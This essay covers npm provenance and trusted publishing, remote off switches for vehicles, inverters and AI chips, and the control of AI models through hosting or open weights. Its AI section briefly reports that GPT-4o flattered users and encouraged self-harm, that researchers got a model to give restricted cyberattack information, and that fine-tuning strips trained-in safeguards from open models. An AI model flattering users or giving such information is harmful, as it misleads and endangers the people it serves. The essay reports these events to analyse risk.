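A provenance record is a signed statement of where and how a piece of software was built. npm began to support these records in April 2023 so that users could connect a package to its public source code, as GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) explained. Trusted publishing is a related system that ties the right to release a package to a build service instead of a stored password. The two usually work together:

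1. A maintainer tells npm which source-code repository may publish the package, and which workflow. A workflow is a file of instructions for the build service.
2. When the workflow runs, the build service gives it a short-lived token that identifies the repository and the workflow.
3. The build software creates a temporary pair of keys. A certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that lasts ten minutes, according to GitHub's *Details on npm provenance*.
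4. The software signs the provenance record, enters it in a public log and deletes the keys.
5. npm compares the token with the maintainer's settings and accepts the package if they match.

A project that no longer stores an npm password can't have one stolen. A stranger who publishes a look-alike package can't produce a record that points to the real project's repository, and nobody can remove an entry from the public log without being noticed.

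Trusted publishing moves authority over releases to the repository, so anyone who steals an account with enough rights there can release the package. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, also warned that a thief with the maintainer's npm account could switch trusted publishing off. It considered the system promising but not yet ready for critical projects.

npm also identified the authorised repository by its name rather than its permanent number. The security company Bloom found more than 1,500 packages that attackers could have exploited as a result, according to Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*. GitHub, which owns npm, fixed this on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported it. Hugging Face had a similar problem with reused account names.

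### What a valid record proves

In August and September 2026, attackers repeatedly published malicious npm packages with valid provenance records. The ChainDrop packages had valid records because the attackers added their files to the real repositories and then started normal releases.

On 28 August, someone with no role in the openapi-react-query-codegen project started its release process, which didn't check whether they were allowed to. The package had about 671,000 downloads a month, according to SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026). The attacker published ten malicious versions, and Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) found that all ten had valid records. npm was still offering one of the ten as the latest version when Sharma described the attack that day in *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Compromised Through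 an Exposed npm Publishing Workflow* (2026).

On 9 September, an intruder used a maintainer's account for the package dforge-mcp for 105 minutes. The intruder changed the release instructions so that no one had to approve a release, then published a malicious version that remained the latest for about 36 minutes. That version's record correctly listed the intruder's change as its source. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) quotes the security company CloudSEK, which described every step as "an authorised action taken with a stolen key". CloudSEK connected the malware to at least 65 public repositories and 22 accounts. Other researchers attribute a related campaign to North Korea, but CloudSEK could not confirm this.

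A valid record proves that a particular build service produced exactly this file, using a particular workflow and a particular version of the source code from a particular repository. It leaves several other things open:

- **Whether the code is safe.** npm's *Generating provenance statements* warns that a record doesn't guarantee the absence of malicious code.
- **Whether the right person started the release.** npm's *Viewing package provenance* tells users that they can "validate that an authorized user published a package". The August case shows that this is too strong, because npm had authorised the workflow and a stranger was running it.
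- **Who that person was.** The OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, explains that these records don't try to connect a package to a verified human identity.
- **Whether the source code came from a branch that the project protects.** A branch is a separate line of changes. The Red Hat attacker published from temporary branches, one of which existed for about a second, and npm accepted the packages because the workflow had the right file name. The records named the branches, but nobody was checking that part.
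- **Whether something interfered with the build.** SLSA places npm's records at its Level 2, which doesn't require a build service to keep one build from affecting another. Level 3 does, and SLSA thinks it would have stopped the TanStack attack.

Users can detect more attacks by checking more of the records' contents. BoostSecurity recommends rejecting packages from unexpected branches. SLSA points out that both builds that published TanStack's malicious packages ended in failure, so an alert for packages from failed builds would have caught them within minutes. But neither check would have helped with ChainDrop, where the malicious files were on the main branch.

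### Second approvals, delays and rebuilds

In July, GitHub (2026) listed the defences it had added to npm and its build service. The most useful may be staged publishing, which holds each release until a maintainer approves it with a second login step. An attacker who controls the build system then also needs the maintainer's phone or security key. BoostSecurity thinks staged publishing would have stopped the Red Hat attack, but maintainers have to switch it on, and users of their packages can't do it for them.

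Other defences use delays. npm now stops important accounts from publishing for 72 hours after a change of email address or the use of a recovery code. Dependabot, a tool that proposes updates to developers, waits three days before suggesting a new version, except for security fixes. These delays give researchers time to find malware and don't require anyone to recognise it in advance.

Programmers who discussed the 72-hour freeze noted that maintainers go on holiday and that attackers like to strike on Fridays. One of them, lrvick, described paying eight dollars for the expired email domain of a package's only author. A password reset would then have let lrvick send code to about 70,000 companies. The author had apparently stopped using the address, so a warning sent there during the freeze would have reached only lrvick.

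Delays of a few days also wouldn't have stopped the xz Utils backdoor, which went unnoticed for about five weeks. Stable Linux distributions weren't affected because they take months to adopt new versions.

Delays work best when built into the tools, because fewer people now choose packages themselves. Adebayo reports that Bloom found AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer in a large company, and nearly 350 on some developers' machines. Bloom sells protection against this risk, but at those rates probably nobody could check each package by hand.

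SLSA also recommends independent rebuilders, who build the program from the public source code on their own machines. If their result differs from the official release, somebody may have tampered with the build. Rebuilding xz Utils directly from its public source code would have produced a program without the backdoor. An infiltrator who knew about the rebuilders would have to put all the malicious code in public view, where a reviewer could find it.

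### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Theft | Infiltration | Lawful sale | Abandonment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signature | Stops anyone without the key | No help | The buyer gets the key | No help |
| Several signatures | Strong if the keys are really separate | Helps if the other signers read the code | Helps if some signers are outside the company | Survives the loss of a few signers |
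| Expiry dates | Limit how long a thief can block updates | No help | No help | Reveal that updates have stopped |
| Replacement of keys | Strong once someone notices | Removes an infiltrator once someone notices | No help unless outsiders can do it | Same as for a sale |
| Trusted publishing | Removes the stored password | No help | The buyer gets the repository | No help |
| Provenance record | Leaves evidence | Exposes code that is missing from the source | No help | No help |
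| Second approval | Strong unless the thief has both logins | The infiltrator can approve | The buyer can approve | No help |
| Delay | Helps if someone is looking | Weak against a patient attacker | Weak against a patient buyer | No help |
| Independent rebuild | Catches tampering during the build | Catches code that is missing from the source | No help | Shows that others can build the program |

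The safeguards work best against theft, because most of them authenticate whoever holds authority over the software. Like ownership vouchers, they don't show whether that person or company should have that authority, so Jia Tan would have passed every login and signature check. Better cryptography can't fix this, because people have to judge whether a buyer is competent and able to pay for harm.

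But a maker can use cryptography to give outside organisations a say in who controls its updates. Suppose the robot company adopts TUF with five root keys and requires three signatures. It keeps two keys and gives one each to a testing laboratory, a consumer organisation and an escrow company. The company's engineers hold the keys for ordinary updates, so urgent fixes don't have to wait for the outside holders. To replace keys, the company needs a signature from one of those holders.

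If the company is sold to an unsuitable buyer, the three outside holders can together cancel the buyer's keys. If the company closes, they can authorise a successor, who would still need the source code and someone to run the servers. No outside holder could take over the robots alone, as an escrow company with the only signing key could. Three holders would have to conspire, or the same thief would have to steal all three of their keys.

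The outside holders would also have a lot of power over a company they don't own. A contract should specify when they may use that power, for example if a buyer won't name the people who can sign updates or if the lists have expired. It should also let the company challenge their decision in court. Few buyers would welcome such a contract, so the founders would probably get a lower price for their shares.

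## Deciding whether to keep a remote off switch

Outside keyholders could stop an unsuitable buyer from sending updates to the robots, but a thief could still use a robot that already works. A maker can guard against this by keeping a remote off switch, meaning any way to disable a product after selling it. Similarly, a company that hosts an AI model can withdraw access to it. A phone's activation lock protects one owner at a time, but a maker's switch may reach every unit it has ever sold.

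Many makers have a remote off switch without having planned one, since whoever controls a product's updates or servers can often stop it. A company that promises to have no off switch gives up little control if it can still install new software whenever it likes.

### Four claims behind the switch

A maker that keeps the switch to prevent harm has to believe four things:

1. Thieves or reckless buyers will misuse the product often enough to matter.
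2. The switch will work against them.
3. Whoever holds the switch will stay responsible for as long as the products run.
4. Nobody will steal the switch or abuse it.

The claim about misuse is doubtful for most household products, because someone who steals a vacuum harms hardly anyone except its owner, and the police can deal with that. But some products are much more dangerous or valuable in the wrong hands. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that smugglers took more than $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia AI chips into China in three months of 2025. FDD Action lobbies for tighter export controls, but the scale is hard to dismiss. A maker would have to show something similar for its own product before this claim could support a switch.

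A competent thief can also defeat a switch by keeping the machine offline or replacing its controller. The switch would then mostly affect honest owners, who leave their machines connected. But if most buyers of stolen combine harvesters can't get around the switch, stolen combines will sell for less and fewer people will steal them.

The claim that the holder will stay responsible is probably the weakest. A tractor can last thirty years, and few companies can promise to have the same owners for that long. iRobot got a new owner and Embodied ran out of money while customers were still using their robots. Whoever buys a maker normally gets its off switch too, so a switch meant to restrain reckless customers can end up under the control of a reckless owner. The maker can reduce this danger by giving outsiders a veto or by making the switch stop working after a fixed date, but it has to do so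 while it is still responsible.

The chipmaker NVIDIA objects most forcefully that someone will steal or abuse the switch. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls built-in switches a gift to hackers and compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Its historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in government access. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says that an AT&T researcher found a major flaw in the access system within a year, and that only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

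Nvidia has an interest in avoiding export restrictions, but its objection to remote off switches is sound for a secret switch that nobody can remove. The objection is weaker against a switch that customers know about, that needs several approvals to use, and that a later update can delete. Nvidia itself accepts features such as remote wiping on phones, because the user controls them. If a maker already has an update channel, a separate switch adds only the risk that someone will misuse the switch but not the channel.

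### Farm machines taken from Melitopol

In spring 2022, Russian troops took all 27 machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol, according to a CNN report republished by CTV News as *Russians plunder US$5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*. They moved some of the machines more than 700 miles to Chechnya and found that someone had locked them remotely. People in Ukraine followed the journey by GPS, which last placed the machines in the village of Zakhan Yurt, Farm Equipment reported.

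The account's only source is a Ukrainian businessman, whom CNN didn't name, as DW pointed out. Reports also differ on who used the switch. Farm Equipment credits the dealership, Agrotek, while others credit John Deere.

If the businessman was right, this is close to the best case for a remote off switch. The theft was obvious, the dealer wanted the same thing as the rightful owners, and nobody was relying on the machines when they stopped. The thieves could still sell the parts, but they couldn't use the machines to harvest. A farmer who owns the same model might worry, though, since somebody can presumably stop that combine in the middle of a harvest too. The farmer would want to know whether that person works for the dealer or the manufacturer.

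### Deye inverters and an exclusive sales agreement

An inverter converts the current from solar panels into the kind a house uses. In November 2024, some inverters built by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and showed an error message, according to heise online's *Photovoltaics*. Two competitors, EG4 Electronics and Luxpowertek (2024), said the messages mentioned exclusivity agreements. This led people to suspect that Deye had disabled inverters sold outside its arrangement with Sol-Ark, an American company that sells Deye-built models under its own name.

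Deye denied this. It told heise online that only "a few inverters" had shown a message, all of them in the United States, and that it had not remotely controlled or affected any device. Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions and hadn't supplied the affected inverters, according to BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*. BornCity also reported that Deye inverters without an internet connection kept working. That suggests the cause came over the internet, but it doesn't prove that someone at Deye sent a command. The number of inverters that stopped remains unclear.

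If Deye did disable them, it used its switch against households that had bought a product openly and done nothing wrong. These households had no part in the agreement between the two companies and no obvious body to complain to. Sol-Ark offered them a discount on replacements until the end of the year, but they would still have had to pay again.

An inverter can also stop working without any dispute. heise online's *Balcony power plants* describes an automatic Deye update after which some small solar systems stopped supplying electricity. The update reached inverters even if their owners had blocked a particular internet address. The outage appears to have been unintended, but it had the same effect on owners as an off switch.

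### A Yutong bus inside a mountain

In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo, tested two electric buses inside a mountain to cut them off from outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong had direct digital access to each of its buses for updates and diagnostics. This access extended, through a Romanian SIM card, to the system controlling the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could therefore "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable.

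The test didn't show that Yutong had ever stopped a bus remotely or planned to, and Ruter didn't report doing so either. The test found that the cameras weren't connected to the internet. RSIS's *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, describes the result as a national security risk, which is stronger than Ruter's wording.

Yutong replied that remote control was "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said it updates buses only with the operator's explicit approval, and that these updates affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not driving. The two accounts conflict over whether the connection can affect the bus's critical systems. If the approval step is only a promise or a setting on Yutong's own servers, it wouldn't stop a hostile employee or an intruder. Ruter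 also mentions that experts found flaws in an update platform Yutong uses, and that the platform's provider has since fixed them.

The VDL bus can't receive software over the air, as Fortune (2025) also reported, so its maker has no remote off switch. But someone has to visit each bus to repair its software. Ruter is trying to keep the benefit of remote updates without the danger. All the Yutong bus's outside communication passes through one point, so Ruter can disconnect the bus there, or delay incoming signals and inspect an update before it reaches the bus. Ruter warns that this will get harder as buses become more automated and their systems more closely connected.

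### Nvidia chips and the Chip Security Act

The dispute over AI chips involves both location checks, which show where a chip is, and off switches, which stop it. China's internet regulator accused Nvidia of building a remote off switch into the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to sell in China within American export limits. Nvidia denied it, as CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports, and the regulator doesn't seem to have published technical proof.

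Some American lawmakers want chips to reveal where they are. One method is to have a trusted server at a known place send the chip a message and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server, because the signal has to travel there and back. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem nearer without copying the secret that identifies it. Slow networks also make chips seem farther away than they are, even when nobody has tampered with them.

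Industry and its critics disagree about whether this would work at scale. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the proposed tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about it. But on 1 December, IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia would require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

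Knowing where a chip is may not be enough. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that a chip in Singapore could belong to Google's cloud or to a Chinese shell company training an AI model. A location check can't distinguish between them, so someone would still have to find out who controls the server.

The American bill has moved away from off switches. The original *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, 2025) would have required the government to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which critics took to include a kill switch. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version offered in June for the annual defence bill, states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. It doesn't forbid a maker from adding either one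 voluntarily.

That version would give Commerce a year to require a way to check whether exported AI chips have been diverted. The options include on-site audits, statements from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, and timed messages. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a smuggler could move chips before a "periodic" audit unless inspectors arrive unannounced. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is practical, and nuclear inspectors already make surprise visits.

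In November, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (Reuters, 2026) reported that lawmakers were pressing for at least four bills on chip exports. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill. It includes the Chip Security Act, according to *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026), an AI-written Swedish news report that draws on other outlets. Congress had not passed the bill as of 9 December, although *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) described the export controls as on a fast track. The wording of any clause on kill switches in the final law will matter because the June version lets Commerce require stronger mechanisms later.

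### How different designs fail

A maker can get some protection against misuse without a switch that stops everything. The table compares six designs by what happens when the holder of the switch is no longer the company that customers trusted, or no longer acts freely.

| Design | If the holder is sold | If it closes | If someone hacks it | If a state orders it to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full remote disablement | The buyer can stop every unit | Nobody can stop a stolen unit or restart a disabled one | The intruder can stop every unit | It can stop every unit |
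| Limited safe mode | The buyer can restrict every unit | Restricted units stay restricted | Units lose some functions but keep the basic ones | Same as for a hack |
| Local override | Owners can undo the buyer's commands | Owners can restart their own units | Owners can recover, one unit at a time | Owners can refuse, unless the order covers them too |
| Approval by several parties | The buyer still needs the others | The others can act if enough remain | The intruder has to get into several organisations | The state needs power over enough of the parties |
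| Permission that expires | The buyer can refuse to renew, or charge for it | Every unit eventually stops | The intruder can block renewals or renew stolen units | It can stop renewing |
| No remote control | The buyer gets no power over existing units | Nothing changes | The intruder gets no power over existing units | It can't comply |

A safe mode limits what a product can do without shutting it down. A stolen tractor might drive at walking pace but not harvest, and an inverter might supply the house but not sell power to the grid. A safe mode does less damage than a full shutdown if it is triggered by mistake or by a hacker, but it also protects less, because a thief may be satisfied with the remaining functions.

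A local override is a code or physical key that lets the owner cancel a remote command. It would have restored a wrongly disabled inverter in minutes. A button on the machine would help a thief as much as the owner, so the owner needs to keep the code or key somewhere else and pass it on when reselling, and many will lose it. A large operator can do better. Ruter's firewall, for example, is in effect an override for a whole fleet of buses.

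If several parties must approve a shutdown, they can use the same kind of signature scheme as for updates. The maker might need agreement from the registered owner or an independent body. Restarting a product should need fewer approvals than stopping it, since a wrongly disabled machine usually does more harm the longer it stays off. If the main worry is a government order, the parties should be in different countries. Collecting approvals is too slow for a runaway machine, which should have an emergency stop that people nearby can reach.

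A product that runs on expiring permission stops working unless the holder keeps renewing the permission. RAND, a research organisation, proposed such a licence for AI chips in January 2024, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. Each licence would allow a limited amount of processing, after which the user would need another. Expiry eventually stops a thief who keeps a machine offline, but it also means that an outage or bankruptcy at the maker can stop honest owners' machines. If a machine renews a 30-day permission every day, a thief who disconnects it can use it for another 30 days, and an honest owner can keep using it through a 30-day failure of the maker's servers. A shorter permission would reduce both periods equally.

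Having no remote control works best when the maker is sold, closes or gets a government order, because it has no control to hand over. But the maker has to give up automatic updates or let owners decide whether to install them, and some owners will then leave security flaws unfixed. If the product connects to the internet, a hacker may be able to use those flaws to switch it off remotely, even though the maker can't.

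### Stopping something that people need to stay alive

Whether a remote shutdown is safe depends on what the machine is being used for. A vacuum can stop safely in the middle of a room, but a bus may not be able to stop safely in a tunnel. An inverter in a house without a grid connection might be powering someone's oxygen concentrator. NVIDIA lists CT scanners and air-traffic radar among the systems that contain its chips, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that disabling chips in health care or critical infrastructure could endanger lives if the system around them can't shut down safely or switch to a backup.

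The holder of the switch often can't tell how people are using a product, especially after a resale. A chip sold to a research laboratory could later run a hospital's scanner. Even if the maker is right that a machine is stolen, switching it off could harm an innocent person who depends on it, such as a patient on a stolen ventilator.

Makers can reduce the danger of a remote off switch by delaying the command until the machine has parked or shut down normally, so that it never interrupts something in progress. They can also warn the user several days ahead and allow an emergency restart on site. Each precaution helps a thief a little. A warning, for example, gives the thief time to disconnect the machine. Makers shouldn't have a remote off switch for a ventilator or a pacemaker, because stopping the device could kill the user and theft is a comparatively small problem.

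### The US connected-vehicle rule

Governments can also restrict who may hold remote control. The US Commerce Department did this for cars in January 2025 with its connected-vehicle rule. From model year 2027, carmakers can't import or sell passenger vehicles in the United States if the software for outside communication or automated driving comes from companies with specified ties to China or Russia. A similar ban on communication hardware begins with model year 2030. Carmakers owned or controlled by China or Russia, or subject to their jurisdiction, can't sell new connected cars in the United States from model year 2027, even if they build them there. Companies must declare that they comply, and the department can authorise exceptions.

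The rule addresses the risk that a government will order a company to stop cars abroad. Even a well-run company with good engineers may have to obey, and neither encryption nor a contract with customers can prevent that. The rule therefore keeps companies exposed to such orders out of the market before anyone depends on their cars.

But like a foreign-investment review, the rule doesn't test the holder's competence or ability to pay. It also leaves out vehicles over 10,000 pounds, so it wouldn't cover a city bus like the one Ruter tested. Because it applies to imports and sales, it doesn't remove anyone's remote access to cars already on the road. If a permitted carmaker got a Chinese owner in 2030, the government would need some other power, such as a foreign-investment review, to protect people who had already bought its cars.

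Software that existed before 17 March 2026 is also exempt, as long as no company with the specified ties maintains or changes it afterwards. A carmaker can therefore keep using Chinese code if a company without those ties takes over its maintenance. The new maintainer would be outside the Chinese government's control but might understand the code less well than the people who wrote it.

Other countries could adopt the same rule against American companies, and China's accusation against Nvidia shows that the suspicion is mutual. Ruter's firewall works whichever country the maker is in. It also helps against hackers and later owners, and it works on buses the operator already has. But a household can't build one for its car. For products that ordinary people buy, a rule about who may hold control is probably easier to enforce than one that relies on each customer to block that control.

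### When a switch lowers the total risk

A maker can compare what a switch prevents with what it might cause. Call the yearly chance that someone misuses a given machine *q*, the share of that harm the switch would prevent *e*, and the harm from one misused machine *h*. Call the added yearly chance that someone wrongly stops every machine *s*, and the damage to each owner *d*. Keeping the switch lowers the expected harm if:

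*q* × *e* × *h* > *s* × *d*

Suppose people steal or misuse 1% of the household robots each year, each case causes $500 of harm, and the switch prevents 60% of that harm. The benefit is 0.01 × 0.6 × $500, or $3 per robot per year. If the switch adds a 0.5% yearly chance that someone wrongly stops the whole fleet, and each household then loses $200, the cost is $1 per robot per year. The switch is worth keeping as long as the chance of a wrongful shutdown is below 1.5% a year.

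Suppose the product is an inverter and a shutdown in winter costs each household $2,000. With the other figures unchanged, the expected cost rises to $10 and the switch does more harm than good. All these numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out individual mistakes, such as disabling a machine that someone honestly bought second-hand. It also treats the damage per household as fixed, but that damage would be greater if 40,000 inverters failed at once than if one did, because repairers would run out of time and parts and the grid might struggle.

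A large maker can't justify a remote off switch just by pointing to how many thefts it would prevent, because having more machines in use also raises, in the same proportion, the number of households that a wrongful shutdown would hit.

Keeping a remote off switch makes most sense when misuse of the machine seriously harms people other than the owner, when the machine can stop safely and when a thief can't easily disconnect the switch. The maker should need someone else's agreement to use the switch, and owners should have a quick way to reverse a mistake. The maker's power to use it should end on a fixed date, or when the company is sold, unless an independent body approves the new holder. A contract should make the maker pay for wrongful shutdowns, because otherwise it has little reason to avoid them.

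A parked combine harvester could meet these conditions if the dealer and the registered farmer both had to approve the lock. For AI chips, location checks seem a better starting point than an off switch, because a false alarm would lead to an investigation instead of shutting down a hospital's systems. A home inverter fails the first condition because a stolen one endangers almost nobody, so its maker should give up the switch.

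## Keeping AI models with accountable holders

An AI model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it responds. They are stored as ordinary files, so anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, alter it and pass it on without asking its developer. The developer's control over the model therefore depends mostly on who else has a copy.

### Hosted services, licensed copies and open weights

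A developer that offers a model as a hosted service keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers send requests over the internet, so the developer can correct or withdraw the model for everyone at once. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes.

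Developers can withdraw AI models very quickly. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic suspended two powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to comply with an American national security order. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models* reports that Fable 5 had been public for only three days. Users lost access by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

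The order reportedly followed a warning from Amazon's chief executive, after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to give restricted information about cyberattacks. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) summarises the reports. Anthropic officials replied that other models had the same weakness. Fable models were available again by November, when Anthropic released version 5.2. But the episode shows that a government can order a developer to withdraw a model if the developer has the means to do so.

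With a licensed copy, the customer runs the model on its own machines under a contract. The US government and Anthropic have argued in court about how much control the developer keeps under this arrangement. The government told a California court that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a war if it thought the military was crossing the company's "red lines", according to The News' *Anthropic AI an unacceptable risk to military, US govt says*. In April 2026, Anthropic told an appeals court that it can't manipulate its model Claude once the Pentagon has deployed it on classified networks, Newsday reported. It also said it can't see how the military uses the model and has no kill switch, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

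The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and Anthropic was challenging the label, so both had a reason to argue as they did. Still, a company can't send commands to a network it can't reach, but it can refuse to supply the next version of its model, or sue if the customer breaks the contract.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up even those options. Casper and colleagues contrast GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but existing copies would keep working. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that developers can't recall weights after releasing them.

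| What the developer can do later | Hosted service | Licensed copy | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop people using the model | Yes, everyone at once | Through the contract or a court | No |
| Fix a fault | Yes, for everyone | If the customer installs the fix | Only for people who choose the new version |
| See how people use it | Yes | If the customer reports it | No |
| Keep safety filters around it | Yes | If the customer cooperates | No |
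| Decide who may have it | Yes | Yes, as far as customers obey the contract | No |
| Keep customers supplied if it closes | Only if someone takes over the servers | Customers keep their copy | Everyone keeps their copy |

The EU AI Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, distinguishes between withdrawing an AI system and recalling it. A withdrawal aims to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while a recall aims to retrieve it from organisations already using it or to disable it there. The developer of an open model can attempt the equivalent of a withdrawal by deleting its download page, but has no practical way to retrieve or disable copies already downloaded.

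### The case for open weights and the case against

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over everyone else's copies. That is a loss if the developer is more responsible than the people who download the model, and a gain if the developer is less responsible than they are, or might become so.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) give a full account of the benefits of open weights in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They work for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes model weights and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Outside researchers can examine an open model for bugs and biases, and check its behaviour against its developer's claims. Some safety research is impossible without the weights. Openness therefore lets many more people judge a model, although it doesn't oblige the developer to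 answer them. Researchers who have the weights but not the training data still can't repeat the training.

Customers with their own copy also don't depend on one supplier. Fable 5's users had no such copy when the service stopped. The UK's AI minister said the main lesson of that withdrawal was that "access to AI capabilities is crucial", according to Sky News' *Anthropic withdraws access to powerful AI model after US government order* (2026). Even without a crisis, a hosted model can change from one month to the next. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists among the benefits of open weights a dependable base that providers can't change or retire, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

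Open weights also help when a company abandons a product. If a companion robot like Moxie ran on an open model, whoever took it over would still need servers and a working update channel, but wouldn't have to negotiate for the model. Customers should keep their own copy of the weights, because someone else may later get the account name they download from.

One argument against releasing models openly is that nobody chooses who holds the copies. The developer can't tell who is misusing the model, and one person who removes its safeguards can share the altered version with thousands of others. Casper and colleagues report that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Products that rely on the same open model also share its flaws, and a correction reaches only the products whose makers install it.

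Open models are also not far behind the best closed ones. AISI tested their ability to carry out cyberattacks and found that GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The models' safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and its results don't cover other dangers such as biological weapons.

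Tse and colleagues reply that running and retraining the largest models takes a lot of computing power, so the danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups. This argument is more convincing for retraining than for running. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 cost about $46 at advertised prices, versus roughly $85 for the closed models it matched.

A hospital that uses the newest closed model to help repair flaws in its systems may be safe by the time an open model can find them, but one that can't afford the repairs gets no benefit from those few months. Defenders can also run open models on their own machines, which matters if they can't send confidential data to a supplier.

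A developer can't withdraw a model's weights once it has published them, but one that waits can still publish later. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set stricter capability limits for open models. Casper and colleagues discuss staged release, in which a developer first offers limited access and watches for unexpected uses before it publishes the weights. Staged release seems a sensible default for the most capable models. For a model that could do little damage in anyone's hands, the benefits of openness will usually outweigh the risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that some models might pose major risks however their developers provide them, so keeping the weights private isn't enough by itself.

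### Do built-in safeguards last?

Developers could publish a model's weights more safely if its safeguards still worked after someone altered the model. Filters that run beside the model don't last, because whoever runs it can switch them off. The only safeguards that might last are those trained into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

So far, extra protections added to open models have not lasted either. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models, five of them with such protections, and could make every one comply with harmful requests while preserving most of its abilities.

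A more durable approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models trained this way withstood more retraining than earlier studies had tried. But in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate that someone with suitable data and skills could reverse even that safeguard for less than $100 at current prices. In their own experiments, they trained protein models without data about viruses, and restoring the lost ability in the largest model took about $80 of computing time.

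*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports the most encouraging recent result. The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, both filtering it out and actively suppressing it throughout training. A model with about a billion parameters then needed 20 times as much retraining to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. That was still only about 2.1 million tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly twenty books of text. The advantage was only threefold in the smallest model, so the method may work even better in large ones, but nobody knows whether the trend continues to models hundreds of times larger.

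Leaving data out of training also works better for some dangers than for others. According to Casper and colleagues, it can limit a model's knowledge of a whole scientific field, but it does less to make the model reliably refuse bad requests. It may not suit cybersecurity at all, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

Users can damage safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues note that retraining a model on harmless data sometimes weakens its safety training. A clinic that adapts an open model to its own records could end up with a less safe model than it downloaded. The clinic should repeat the safety tests after retraining instead of relying on the developer's results.

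### When someone who alters a model becomes its provider

If a model's safeguards don't survive alteration, the law could make whoever alters it answer for the result. Article 25 of the AI Act does this for high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider, so the European Commission (2025) gave its interpretation in guidelines.

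A company becomes the provider of a model it has altered only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most capable models). As an indication, the Commission looks at whether the alteration took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps.

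If a developer trained a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold is a third of that, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that retrains the model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP therefore becomes the provider of the new version, while one that uses 10²² FLOP does not, because that is only a six-hundredth of the original compute.

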